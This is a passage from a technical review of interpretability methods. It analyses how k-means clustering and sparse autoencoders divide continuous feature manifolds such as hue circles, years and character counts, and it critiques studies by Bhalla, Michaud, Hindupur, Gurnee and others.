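Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result about where the centroids lie. Let M₁ and M₂ be two manifolds in perpendicular subspaces, and let every activation be a sum m₁ + m₂ of one point from each. Suppose a set of reference points, or landmarks, covers these sums closely. Every landmark is then within a small distance ε of some sum, and every sum is within ε of some landmark. Their Lemma 1 states that for every landmark P,

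distance(P, M₁) ≥ min ‖m₂‖ − ε

where the minimum runs over all points m₂ of M₂. The proof is short. Each landmark equals m₁ + m₂ + r, where the error r is no longer than ε. Every point of M₁ has a zero component in the second subspace, while the landmark's component there has length at least ‖m₂‖ − ε. The landmark must therefore be at least that far from every point of M₁.

The lemma concerns methods that rebuild an activation as a weighted average of landmarks. K-means, the simplest case, puts all the weight on one centroid, and the argument applies to it whenever the centroids cover the data this closely. In the example with two circles, every centroid in the 12-by-12 grid is at a distance of about 0.99 from the hue circle. Each centroid stands for a combination such as "blue, between six and eight in the morning" rather than blue alone.

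Giving each activation partial membership in several clusters doesn't solve this. Halfway between two landmarks, the hue component is the midpoint of two hues, which lies inside the circle rather than on it. The same is true of the time component. The two concepts also share the same weights, so changing the weights to shift the hue will generally shift the time as well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that giving each concept its own group of weights could avoid the problem, but they leave this to future research.

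The lemma applies only if M₂ does not contain zero, which means the second concept must contribute something to every activation. If most inputs had a hue but no time of day, many activations would lie on the hue circle, and some of the centroids could too. How much the lemma matters in practice therefore depends on how often concepts occur together.

Distance from M₁ is also harmless if it comes from a constant offset. When a researcher runs many values of one concept through a fixed sentence template, the template adds roughly the same offset each time, so the centroids trace a shifted copy of the concept's manifold. Distance becomes a problem when the context varies between inputs, as it does in ordinary text and photographs.

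K-means minimises total squared distance, so it can miss a concept entirely when another concept varies more. Suppose the circle for time has radius 3 and the one for hue has radius 1. With 12 centroids, dividing only the time circle leaves 12 percent of the variance unexplained, while dividing the time circle into six arcs and the hue circle into two leaves 14 percent. The first solution fits better but doesn't separate hues, so a researcher who looked only at its clusters could conclude that the model doesn't represent hue.

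Context can have a large effect in a real model. In the weekday excerpts, the seven days separated clearly only after the researchers subtracted the effect of context. In the DINOv3 study, the cluster that best matched the category "person" responded to roads. That cluster may also reflect context rather than the concept, since people and roads often appear in the same pictures, but a single example can't rule out other explanations.

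### Reconstruction, purity and coverage

Clustering does well at producing a compact summary. Beattie and colleagues fitted each method to patches from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and measured the reconstruction error as a share of the variance. They then used ADE20K, a set of images with 151 labelled categories, to test how well individual clusters or latents matched a category. Purity is the share of the 16 highest-scoring patches that have the same label. A category counts as recovered if some cluster or latent reaches an average precision of at least 0.3, which requires finding a good part of the category without too many false alarms.

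| Method | Active entries per patch | Reconstruction error | Purity | Categories recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1 | 0.508 | 0.795 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 256 | 0.288 | 0.612 | 7.9% |
| SemiNMF | 256 | 0.298 | 0.696 | 7.9% |
| ReLU SAE | 379 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 6.5 | 0.591 | 0.808 | 40.5% |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 64 | 0.207 | 0.788 | 57.6% |

PCA describes the data by their main directions of variation. SemiNMF is similar, but the coefficients on its directions can't be negative. A Matryoshka SAE is trained so that its first few latents alone can roughly reconstruct the data.

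K-means explains about 49 percent of the variance with a single entry per patch. The Matryoshka SAE explains less with six or seven latents, though Beattie and colleagues selected each SAE for how well its latents matched categories, not for its reconstruction. Storing the k-means description of a patch takes only 14 bits, enough to pick one of 16,384 centroids. Beattie and colleagues describe k-means as competitive on reconstruction for a given sparsity.

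The k-means clusters are also pure, but they recover only about 4 of the 151 categories, compared with about 40 for the ReLU SAE. This is partly because the clusters are so small. A category that covers 1 percent of all patches would fill about 164 clusters of average size, so even a perfectly pure cluster would contain only 0.6 percent of the category, far below the nearly 30 percent needed to count as a recovery. K-means may have divided "car" into accurate but far too narrow clusters, such as "red car door in sunlight".

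The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to k-means. It might have recovered more categories with a few hundred clusters, but Beattie and colleagues report only one setting. Fewer clusters would help only if the categories varied more than their context; otherwise the larger clusters might correspond to lighting or background. Results for several values of k would show how much of the poor score comes from narrow clusters and how much from mixing concepts with context.

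The study needs a useful index. An entry that reliably leads a biologist to pictures of a dorsal fin is valuable whether or not the model represents dorsal fins as a separate concept. The rediscovery tests suit that purpose well. They also show why good reconstruction is weak evidence about concepts, since methods with similar reconstruction quality can differ widely in how well their entries match categories.

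Goldberg and colleagues also use their centroids to detect whether an image contains a concept, such as a car. They take the highest score of any patch and compare it with a threshold. This method doesn't use the borders between clusters, so it doesn't matter if those borders are arbitrary. One of their findings suggests that concepts would be hard to separate with borders anyway. In one set of images, even at the best layer, only about 40 percent of the patches that people had labelled with a concept scored above nearly all the patches from images without it. That figure comes from concept vectors trained on labels, but they report the same general pattern for k-means centroids. Detection generally worked best when only the top 5 to 10 percent of the labelled patches exceeded the threshold, so a centroid can show that a concept is present without showing where it begins or ends.

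### Removing a cluster or steering with it

A stronger test of a cluster is whether changing the activations along its direction affects behaviour. Garg and colleagues took the most influential word in each sentence, found its nearest codebook entry and removed that entry's direction from the model's representation of the sentence. They then measured how much this reduced a probe's accuracy in classifying the sentences by sentiment, toxicity or news topic. They repeated this with ordinary cluster centroids and SAEs.

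Plain clustering performed well. Across 12 combinations of three data sets and four models, removing its directions did the most damage in 3, compared with 5 for the new method. Removing them did more damage than either of the two SAE baselines in 8 of the 12, even though the SAE test removed the directions of several latents at once.

A larger drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a better concept. A centroid is an average activation, so it includes everything its members have in common, even context, and removing it may remove much more than the labeled concept. In the largest drop, one model's accuracy on film reviews fell to 6 percent, although guessing between positive and negative would be right about half the time. Removing the direction had reversed most of the probe's answers instead of leaving it without information. The direction clearly matters to the probe, but that isn't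 evidence that the model has a separate category there.

Garg and colleagues prefer discrete codes partly because people reason in discrete categories. Their test with human annotators supports this argument about readers. Annotators who saw the new method's concepts could work out the model's prediction 78 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for clustering. But neither the argument nor the test gives a reason to think that the model's own representation is discrete. The part of their network that predicts the higher layer also receives the original activations, so graded information can bypass the codebook. Even perfect predictions would therefore not show that the codebook had captured everything the model represents.

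Venhoff and colleagues came closest to testing whether the categories are parts of a mechanism. Each reasoning model they studied was made by training a base model further. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers found the most active category in the reasoning model and steered the base model with that category's vector. They trained these vectors separately because the directions that explain the most variance in an SAE may not be the ones that affect behaviour. On three sets of mathematics problems, steering closed an average of about 76 percent of the performance gap for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 percent for those trained to imitate another model's reasoning.

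The 76 percent is good evidence that a short list of categories can work as a set of controls, since 5 to 15 vectors are too few for the steered model to have stored the answers. But the paper also describes the categories as "reasoning mechanisms", the individual operations from which reasoning is built, which implies that each category is a distinct kind of operation. A list that divided one of these operations in two, or that cut a gradual range of behaviour at different points, might control the model just as well. Repeating the experiment with the same activations divided arbitrarily into the same number of categories would help to settle this. If the steered model still closed most of the gap, the placement of the category boundaries would explain little of the original success.

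The scores used to set the number of categories were about equally good for both types of reasoning model, but the vectors built from those categories differed greatly in their effect, at 76 and 11 percent. Venhoff and colleagues attribute this difference to the base models, which may lack some of the behaviours that imitation teaches. If so, the 11 percent is not evidence against the categories as a description of the reasoning models. But it does mean that categories can be consistent, complete and easy to tell apart in words without producing vectors that control a model effectively.

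## How a sparse autoencoder divides a continuous manifold

A sparse autoencoder adds latents together, so it can use some for hue and others for time of day, whereas k-means needs an entry for every combination. But the autoencoder still has to cover the circle of hues with a finite number of directions. How it does so depends on how the encoder picks the active latents, how training penalises them, and how many latents there are. Figures for circles and segments without a named source are again direct calculations.

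### From one active latent to several

An SAE divides activation space into regions, one for each set of latents that can be active together. Within each region, the output is a fixed matrix times the activation, plus a constant. K-means also divides the space into regions, but its output is the same point, the centroid, everywhere in a region. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes SAEs as a generalisation of k-means.

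The resemblance is closest for TopK SAEs. Budd and colleagues prove that the K latents such an SAE keeps are those with the smallest values of

‖x − wᵢ‖² − αᵢ

where wᵢ is the latent's encoder vector and αᵢ depends on that vector's length and the latent's bias. If αᵢ is the same for every latent, the active latents are simply those with the K nearest encoder vectors. K-means uses the same rule with K = 1, and with centroids in place of encoder vectors.

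Suppose a TopK SAE has N latents whose directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with no biases and one active latent per input. Each point on the circle activates the latent closest to it in angle, so the circle splits into N equal arcs, just as in k-means. The latent's strength is cos φ, where φ is the angle between the point and the latent's direction. The strength is the same on both sides of the direction, so it can't show whether a hue lies towards red or towards yellow. Seven latents explain 93.6 percent of the variance, compared with 93.5 percent for seven k-means clusters.

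The graded strength is much more useful when points differ in distance from zero. With one active latent, an SAE groups points by direction and records their intensity as the latent's strength. A faint red and an intense red in the same direction activate the same latent at different strengths, while k-means might need several centroids for them.

*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), which introduced the TopK encoder, describes a similar grouping during training. When only 15 latents could be active for each image of a handwritten digit, the first few passes through the data assigned latents to groups of images "in a manner similar to k-means clustering". Latents that were not assigned to a group early on received no further training and stayed unused. To prevent this, Makhzani and Frey started with 100 active latents and gradually reduced the number to 15. How an SAE divides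 its data can therefore depend on the training schedule as well as on the data.

With two active latents, the SAE no longer has to lose the position within an arc. Let δ = 2π/N be the angle between neighbouring directions, and let φ be the angle from the first of two neighbours to the point. The SAE can then rebuild the point exactly with the strengths

z₁ = sin(δ − φ) / sin δ and z₂ = sin φ / sin δ

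As the point moves from the first direction to the second, z₁ falls from 1 to 0 and z₂ rises from 0 to 1. Their ratio gives the exact angle, so someone who reads the latents' strengths can recover a continuous hue. Knowing only which latents are active narrows the point down to one of N separate arcs.

Budd and colleagues also compare SAEs with local PCA, the most accurate method that uses a separate linear description in each region. Local PCA forms clusters similar to those of k-means and gives each cluster its own axes. On the circle, seven arcs with one local axis each explain 99.9 percent of the variance. The disadvantage is that a coordinate in one arc is unrelated to the coordinate in the next. An SAE shares its latents between regions, so a latent for orange can help reconstruct both reddish and yellowish oranges. In a small experiment with 100 points in three clusters, TopK SAEs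 had a lower error than k-means but a higher one than local PCA.

### What it costs to cover a circle

With two active latents, three directions are enough to rebuild every point on the circle, so adding more can't improve the reconstruction. But it can still reduce the sparsity penalty, which depends on the total strength of the active latents. For a point between two neighbours, this total is

z₁ + z₂ = cos(φ − π/N) / cos(π/N)

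It equals 1 if the point lies exactly along a latent's direction and is highest halfway between two directions. Its average around the circle is

tan(π/N) / (π/N)

| Number of latents | Average total strength | Cosine between neighbouring directions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.654 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.97 |

The average can never fall below 1. For large N it exceeds 1 by about π²/(3N²), which is also roughly the share of the variance that k-means leaves unexplained with N clusters. A finer division reduces the error in k-means, while in this SAE the error is already zero and a finer division reduces only the penalty. Sparsity alone therefore favours cutting the continuous circle into more pieces. The benefit soon becomes small. Going from 4 latents to 8 lowers the average by 0.218, going from 8 to 24 lowers it by 0.049, and no further increase can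 lower it by more than 0.006.

Rotating all the directions together leaves the average unchanged, so two equally good SAEs can divide the circle in different places. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as one reason SAEs trained on the same data often learn different latents.

A straight segment doesn't have this problem if it is centred on zero, or if the decoder's constant accounts for its offset. Two latents, one for each direction along the segment, can reconstruct every point at the lowest possible penalty. Adding more latents brings no benefit, unlike adding clusters in k-means.

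The exact strengths for the circle assume an ideal encoder. They require each latent to peak sharply at its own direction, but a ReLU latent follows a smooth cosine curve above a threshold. With four latents there is no conflict, because the ideal strengths are themselves cosines. With eight, suppose each latent is active within 45 degrees of its direction. With the best overall scaling, the SAE explains 99.1 percent of the variance, but the distance of the rebuilt points from the centre varies from 0.80 along the latents' directions to 1.09 halfway between them. The reconstruction therefore has eight bulges that come entirely from the SAE.

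TopK SAEs don't penalize activation strength, but their limit on the number of active latents can create a similar pressure to divide the circle finely. If an input involves many concepts and only one active latent is available for hue, the error again falls as about π²/(3N²), where N is the number of hue latents. If two are available, four hue latents are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly.

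Experiments with trained SAEs agree with the calculation for the penalty. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle. SAEs with more latents reached a slightly lower loss by making each latent active on a shorter arc, and the loss could keep falling until dozens of latents represented the circle.

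### When one manifold takes latents from other concepts

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, so any it uses to divide the circle more finely are unavailable for other concepts. Michaud and colleagues asked whether common manifolds could take up so many latents that the SAE missed rarer concepts. They adapted Ari Brill's 2024 model of how neural networks improve with size.

Their model assumes that each latent serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then a sum over concepts:

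Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is how often concept i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains with that many latents. Training then amounts to dividing N latents among the concepts to minimize this sum. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

If every concept is a single direction that is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each. A sparse autoencoder with N latents then does best by using one for each of the N most common concepts, so doubling the number of latents doubles the number of concepts found.

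Manifolds can change this because they keep benefiting from additional latents. In the model, the ith most common concept occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss for each concept falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. The larger α is, the more steeply frequency drops from common concepts to rare ones. If β is small, the loss falls slowly, so a manifold can use many latents and still benefit from more.

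In the best allocation, one more latent brings the same benefit wherever it goes. This gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is greater than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, the most common manifolds take most of the new latents, and the number of concepts found grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.05, this is about N^0.62, so ten times as many latents yield only about four times as many concepts.

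A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents, where the most common concept was a manifold and every other concept needed just one latent. When β was far below α, the SAE used 97 million latents on the manifold and found only 3 million concepts.

The circle is unlikely to do this. Only the part of the loss that extra latents can remove affects the allocation, and on the circle that part shrinks as n^−2 (β = 2). By a rough calculation, a circle in the same simulation would take about 10,000 of the 100 million latents. That is far more than it would need to represent hue usefully, but it would leave almost as many latents for other features.

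Manifolds with more dimensions are a greater risk, because halving the spacing between directions takes many more latents. With n latents on a manifold of intrinsic dimension D, the removable loss should fall roughly as n^(−2/D). If α is 0.5, the risk arises above four dimensions. The concepts that researchers usually plot, such as weekdays, ages and temperatures, have one or two dimensions.

### Varying intensity and the evidence from real SAEs

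Michaud and colleagues estimated β by training SAEs on the surfaces of spheres in several dimensions. In six to eight dimensions the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a β of about 0.05, so going from 100 latents to 10,000 reduced the loss by only about a fifth. But this β seems to describe the total loss, including the part that no number of latents can remove, so it probably understates how quickly the removable part fell and overstates the risk.

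When the distance from zero varied between 0.5 and 2 instead, the loss stopped falling once the SAE had about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. This happened with both ReLU and JumpReLU, a variant that sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged.

The threshold probably explains the difference. A ReLU latent that responds only to a short arc needs a threshold high enough to exclude the rest of the circle. Suppose eight latents each respond within 45 degrees of their own direction when the radius is 1. At radius 0.5, every point falls below the threshold and no latent is active. At radius 2, each latent responds within 69 degrees, so about three are active at once. Four latents along the positive and negative axes need no threshold, so they work equally well at every radius.

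Concepts in real models often vary in intensity. In the weekday circles that Engels and colleagues found, for example, intensity sets the radius. Michaud and colleagues think this variation is probably the strongest argument against the idea that manifolds absorb huge numbers of latents in practice. The argument may not apply to TopK SAEs, which they didn't test in this way. A TopK encoder compares latents with each other instead of with a fixed threshold. Without biases, its choice of latents depends only on angle, so it could divide circles of every radius at the same places.

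The value of α in real models is also uncertain. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often they were active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57. They suggest this means α is about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent corresponds to one concept. But in their own formula the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative. If concept frequencies fall that slowly, the SAE gains relatively more from representing rare concepts, and a manifold is less likely to take up the latents they would use. Tiling also changes how often latents are active, so their frequencies are an unreliable guide to those of the underlying concepts.

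Another test for dense tiling is whether decoder directions have very close neighbours. In the Gemma Scope SAEs that Michaud and colleagues studied, most directions didn't. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined more closely, each of those neighbours was inactive across more than 250 million tokens. Many of the latents still in use responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had started to tile a manifold and then stopped using some of the latents.

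In an SAE trained on the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of the latents had very similar neighbours. These similar latents could cover different parts of a manifold, or they could be duplicates.

This check can find only very dense tilings. When latents divide a circle evenly, neighbouring latents don't reach a cosine of 0.97 until there are about 26 of them, and with ten the cosine is only 0.81. The Gemma results are therefore some evidence against manifolds absorbing thousands of latents, but they don't rule out a division of hue into ten arbitrary pieces. Michaud and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether real SAEs are in the wasteful regime.

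### When a small group captures a manifold

The alternative to tiling the circle is capture, in which one small, fixed group of latents covers all of it. Bhalla and colleagues define this precisely. Let k be the manifold's embedding dimension. An SAE captures the manifold at precision ε if there is a set S of at most k latents such that

‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε, where the sum runs over the latents i in S

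for every point x on the manifold. The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. The same few latents must work everywhere, so no latent represents a particular stretch of the manifold. They act as coordinate axes, and their strengths change continuously as x moves.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from accurate reconstruction under certain conditions. There must be k latents whose directions span the manifold's subspace, and the decoder directions must not be too similar. Their measure of similarity is the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between any two decoder directions of length one. The theorem requires

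μ < 1/(2k − 1)

This is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a sphere. If the reconstruction error is at most e, an idealised decoder captures the manifold with an error proportional to e.

The similarity condition matters because an SAE could use either of two nearly identical directions for the same point, and might switch between them along the manifold. The proof compares the SAE's strengths with a set that uses only the k chosen latents. Both sets produce nearly the same point, so the directions, weighted by the differences in strength, must nearly sum to zero. If the directions are different enough, this can happen only if the other latents contribute very little. The guarantee weakens as μ approaches the limit. For a circle with μ = 0.3, the bound on the other latents' contribution is ten times as large as with perpendicular directions, ignoring a constant that also depends on μ.

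The theorem describes when an SAE will use a suitable group of latents, but not whether training will produce one. It also doesn't cover densely tiled circles. With eight evenly spaced latents, neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.71, far above 1/3. Because μ depends on the most similar pair in the whole SAE, two near-duplicate latents for an unrelated concept also break the condition for the circle.

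The theorem's idealised decoder can also use negative strengths. It uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the direction most similar to what remains unexplained and then recalculates all the strengths. With negative strengths, two perpendicular directions can rebuild a whole circle centred on zero. A ReLU SAE needs at least three directions in the circle's plane to do the same, because its latents can't be negative. Among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute inner product of at least 1/2, so the condition can't hold for such an SAE, even if its reconstruction is perfect.

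Two non-negative latents can be enough if the circle is far enough from zero to lie entirely between their directions. Otherwise, the natural solution is four latents along the positive and negative axes. These form a small, fixed group that spans the whole circle, so they capture the circle in the ordinary sense, though not under a definition that allows only two latents.

Even if the right directions exist, a trained encoder may not choose them. Orthogonal matching pursuit can correct itself over several steps, while an SAE makes its choice in one pass. Makhzani and Frey give a condition under which one pass is certain to find the k correct latents when the encoder and decoder use the same directions:

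kμ ≤ z_min / (2·z_max)

where z_min and z_max are the smallest and largest correct strengths. On a circle, one strength falls to zero whenever the point crosses another latent's direction, so the condition always fails there unless μ is zero. If μ is 0.1 and the two latents are nearly perpendicular, the guarantee covers only about half of the arc between them. The practical effect may be small, because a latent with a strength near zero contributes little to the reconstruction. But Bhalla and colleagues do acknowledge the general gap between their idealised procedure and a trained encoder.

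### Shattering and dilution

If an SAE has more latents for a manifold than spanning it requires, the SAE can instead tile the manifold, with different latents covering different stretches. Bhalla and colleagues compare this to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are each active when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. The combination of active cells indicates the animal's position, and no single cell represents the whole space.

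In shattering, one of two proposed forms of tiling, the sets of active latents for different stretches of the manifold hardly overlap. On a manifold of colors, one latent might cover reds, another oranges and a third yellows. The number of latents depends on the size of the manifold, not its embedding dimension, because a larger manifold needs more tiles.

In dilution, several latents are active at each point on the manifold, and the set of active latents changes gradually along it. Many latents redundantly describe the same stretch, and no group as small as the embedding dimension covers the whole manifold. Bhalla and colleagues say that the total number of latents is often about ten times the embedding dimension, which would mean about 20 for a circle, whose embedding dimension is two.

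A shattered manifold gives latents that are easy to name, such as "orange", but makes them look like separate categories. The latents of a diluted manifold are harder to name, because each explains only part of what is happening in its stretch of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues regard dilution as the real problem for interpretability, but shattering may be more misleading for someone who wants to know whether a concept is discrete, because its easily named latents give no obvious sign that anything is wrong.

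In principle, the patterns also differ in which latents are active together. Bhalla and colleagues expect latents that capture a manifold to be active together, latents that shatter it to exclude each other, and latents that dilute it to show a mix of both. The four-latent circle doesn't fit this scheme, because latents on opposite sides are never active together and those on perpendicular axes are active together only as often as expected by chance. An SAE that spans the circle efficiently could therefore look like one that fragments it, which matters for methods that group latents by their joint activity.

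### A test with 48 known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial data, where they knew the correct answer. They used eight types of manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. Each type had six versions with different proportions, making 48 manifolds. They rescaled the manifolds to the same average size so that large ones wouldn't dominate, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space.

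Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. The researchers generated two million such points and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents. The number of active latents ranged from 3 to 25.

To measure capture, they took one manifold at a time and repeatedly picked the decoder direction that explained the most remaining variation. They kept only the strengths of the chosen latents and checked how well these rebuilt the manifold's contribution. A score near 1, using as many latents as the manifold's embedding dimension, would indicate capture. They also counted the latents active on at least a tenth of the manifold's points and measured how widely each latent's active points were spread.

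The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents per input. The researchers describe SAEs with fewer active latents as shattering the manifolds and those with many more as diluting them, with several redundant latents responding to each point.

The dilution result makes sense because a TopK encoder must select K latents even when fewer are enough to rebuild a point, so it tends to fill the remaining places with overlapping latents. The result is good evidence that allowing more active latents doesn't necessarily give a cleaner description.

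The evidence for shattering is weaker. If capture peaks at four active latents, the only lower setting they tested was three, which is less than one latent per manifold because every data point contains four manifolds. The latents at this setting were also broadly shared between manifolds, unlike the separate tiles in the definition of shattering.

The peak at four active latents is also surprising. The manifolds have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so capturing four manifolds at once should take about ten active latents. Grouping latents by their joint activity gave the cleanest groups with roughly 8 to 16 active, which is much closer to this estimate. The best number of active latents therefore seems to depend on how one measures success.

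The capture score itself may be partly responsible, because it can leave out latents that point in opposite directions. Suppose an SAE reconstructs a circle perfectly with four latents, one for each direction along two axes. Once the procedure has chosen one latent on each axis, their opposites explain nothing new, so it doesn't choose them. But each chosen latent is zero on the other side of its axis, so the score is only 0.5. On real models too, a low score can therefore mean either that the SAE has fragmented the manifold or that it has used this kind of four-latent solution.

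### What each encoder assumes

The benchmark used only TopK SAEs, and other encoders divide the same manifold differently. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so on a straight line it can respond to everything above 20, but it can respond to only the interval from 10 to 20 if the line bends. A TopK latent can respond to an interval even on a straight line, because neighbouring latents can have higher pre-activations beyond both ends. Whether a latent responds to "numbers between 10 and 20" may therefore depend on the type of SAE as well as on the model's number line.

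Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, tested how such differences affect which concepts an SAE finds. They trained several kinds of SAE on clusters in a plane, some closer to the origin than others. A straight line could separate an outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one. They scored each latent by how completely and exclusively it picked out a cluster, with 1 as a perfect score. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK latents scored somewhat poorly on both.

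TopK is also weak on concepts with more than K dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU partly avoid this weakness by activating more latents for such concepts.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both problems. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and the latent's strength depends on the squared distance from the input to that point. Sparsemax turns these distances into non-negative strengths that add up to 1, many of them zero, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs.

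SpaDE found both the inner and the outer clusters perfectly. It also had the most specific latents of the SAEs tested on DINOv2, an image model, and on a small language model trained on an artificial grammar. On DINOv2, some of its latents each perfectly matched one of ten object classes, such as French horns or petrol pumps.

These tests support the claim that different SAEs can extract different sets of features from the same activations. They don't show that SpaDE is better for continuous concepts, because the artificial data consisted of separate clusters and the scores favoured latents that each matched a single category. Hindupur and colleagues count SpaDE's tiling of the regions occupied by concepts as a success, whereas Bhalla and colleagues treat tiling as a form of fragmentation. Tiling is useful for recognising French horns, but it would divide a circle of hues arbitrarily, as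 k-means does.

A concept can be fully present in the combined activity of an SAE's latents even when no single latent represents it. In the four-latent circle, for example, no latent picks out orange, but the four strengths together identify every hue exactly. Hindupur and colleagues' scores for individual latents are therefore not enough to establish their conclusion that an SAE determines which concepts a researcher can see at all.

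SpaDE has a further limitation, which Hindupur and colleagues partly acknowledge. They tested it only on concepts for which each input belonged to one category. When an activation combines a hue with a time of day, its distance to a prototype depends on both, so SpaDE's prototypes would represent combinations of the two, as k-means centroids do.

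## What sparse autoencoders do to continuous structure in trained models

In theory, a sparse autoencoder can represent a continuous concept with one small group of latents or spread it over many, and the mathematics doesn't determine which of these training will produce. Researchers have examined the latents for continuous concepts in three trained networks: a language model that represents years, weekdays and temperatures, another that counts the characters in a line, and an image model that detects curves. In each network, individual latents respond to only part of the concept. Some of this division may come from the network or the text rather than from the autoencoder.

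### Years, days and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where they had plotted smooth curves for temperature, age and other concepts. They used five designs: ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input. An activation in this layer has 4,096 numbers, and the SAEs had 8 or 16 times as many latents (32,768 or 65,536). They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of The Pile, a public collection of text, and analysed only those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance, which were 16 of the 25 according to their table.

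They then measured how well a growing set of latents reconstructed each concept, as they had for the artificial manifolds. This score levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension. If the SAEs had captured the concepts, it would have levelled off once the number of latents reached that dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute concepts.

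That conclusion is probably right for most of the concepts, but the curve averages over concepts and SAEs, so the SAEs could have captured a few concepts without the average showing it. The score is also too low for compact solutions that use opposite latents, such as the four-latent circle.

The responses of single latents are easier to interpret. Across the years, each latent's activation rose and fell smoothly over part of the range, and neighbouring latents overlapped. In most of the SAEs, some latents followed the year's last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. On the temperature curve, one latent responded at the cold end and another at the hot end. For the weekdays, the researchers sampled points throughout the space around the circle and recorded which latent responded most strongly at each. Every day had its own region, which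 was a wedge in TopK SAEs and had flat boundaries in ReLU SAEs, as expected from their encoders.

The latents for years may reflect how the text is tokenized rather than fragmentation of continuous structure. Llama 3's tokenizer breaks numbers into chunks of at most three digits, so it reads 1987 as "198" followed by "7". Bhalla and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token, which for a year is its final digit. A latent that becomes active every ten years may therefore be responding to the token "7", and a latent for the 1980s to the token "198" just before it. Because these tokens are already separate in the text, an SAE that gives each its own latent hasn't divided anything continuous. Prompts that identify a year without writing it, such as "the year the Berlin Wall fell", would help to check this. If the last-digit latents were still active, the tokens couldn't explain them.

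Temperature is a cleaner test, because every temperature prompt ended in the same word, "outside". The weekday plot is the least informative of the three. It assigns a latent to every sampled point, including points between the days where the model may never put an activation, so it would look like a tiled disc even if the model had only seven states. (The researchers did shrink the points that the SAE reconstructed badly, but good reconstruction doesn't show that a point occurs naturally.)

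Most of the paper's authors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that is developing alternatives to SAEs and so has an interest in SAEs looking inadequate for curved concepts. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's post about the paper, mentions new architectures in development, and the company elsewhere presents its Block-Sparse Featurizers as a "simple, viable alternative". The researchers have released their code, so others can check the measurements. The claim that continuous structure explains many of the known problems with SAEs needs more scrutiny, because the researchers mostly argue for it without testing it.

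### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Emails, source code and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict such text, a model has to determine whether the next word will fit on the line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places.

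The researchers examined a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that draws on several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million latents depended on the number of characters since the last line break. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most character counts, two latents were active, and the latents for higher counts covered wider ranges.

The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95 percent of its variance. The ten latents alone reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. They tile the curve with relatively few directions. Spanning six dimensions takes at least six, and dilution at the ratio Bhalla and colleagues describe would take about 60. But ten may be an undercount, because Gurnee and colleagues selected latents whose average response was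 smooth and varied strongly with the count.

There is good evidence that the model uses the curve as a whole. To detect the end of a line, some attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, rotate the curve for the character count so that it lines up, at a fixed offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The same rotation works for every count, whereas a description in latents needs a separate interaction for each pair of count and width latents that a head connects. The description in latents may be accurate but needlessly complicated, a problem Gurnee and colleagues call the "complexity tax".

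They also say they probably couldn't have found the mechanism without the latents. They had first tried probes and swapping activations, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities the model was tracking. For example, they hadn't thought to separate the character count from the line width. So an SAE or crosscoder can be the best way to discover a curve even when it fragments that curve.

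### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

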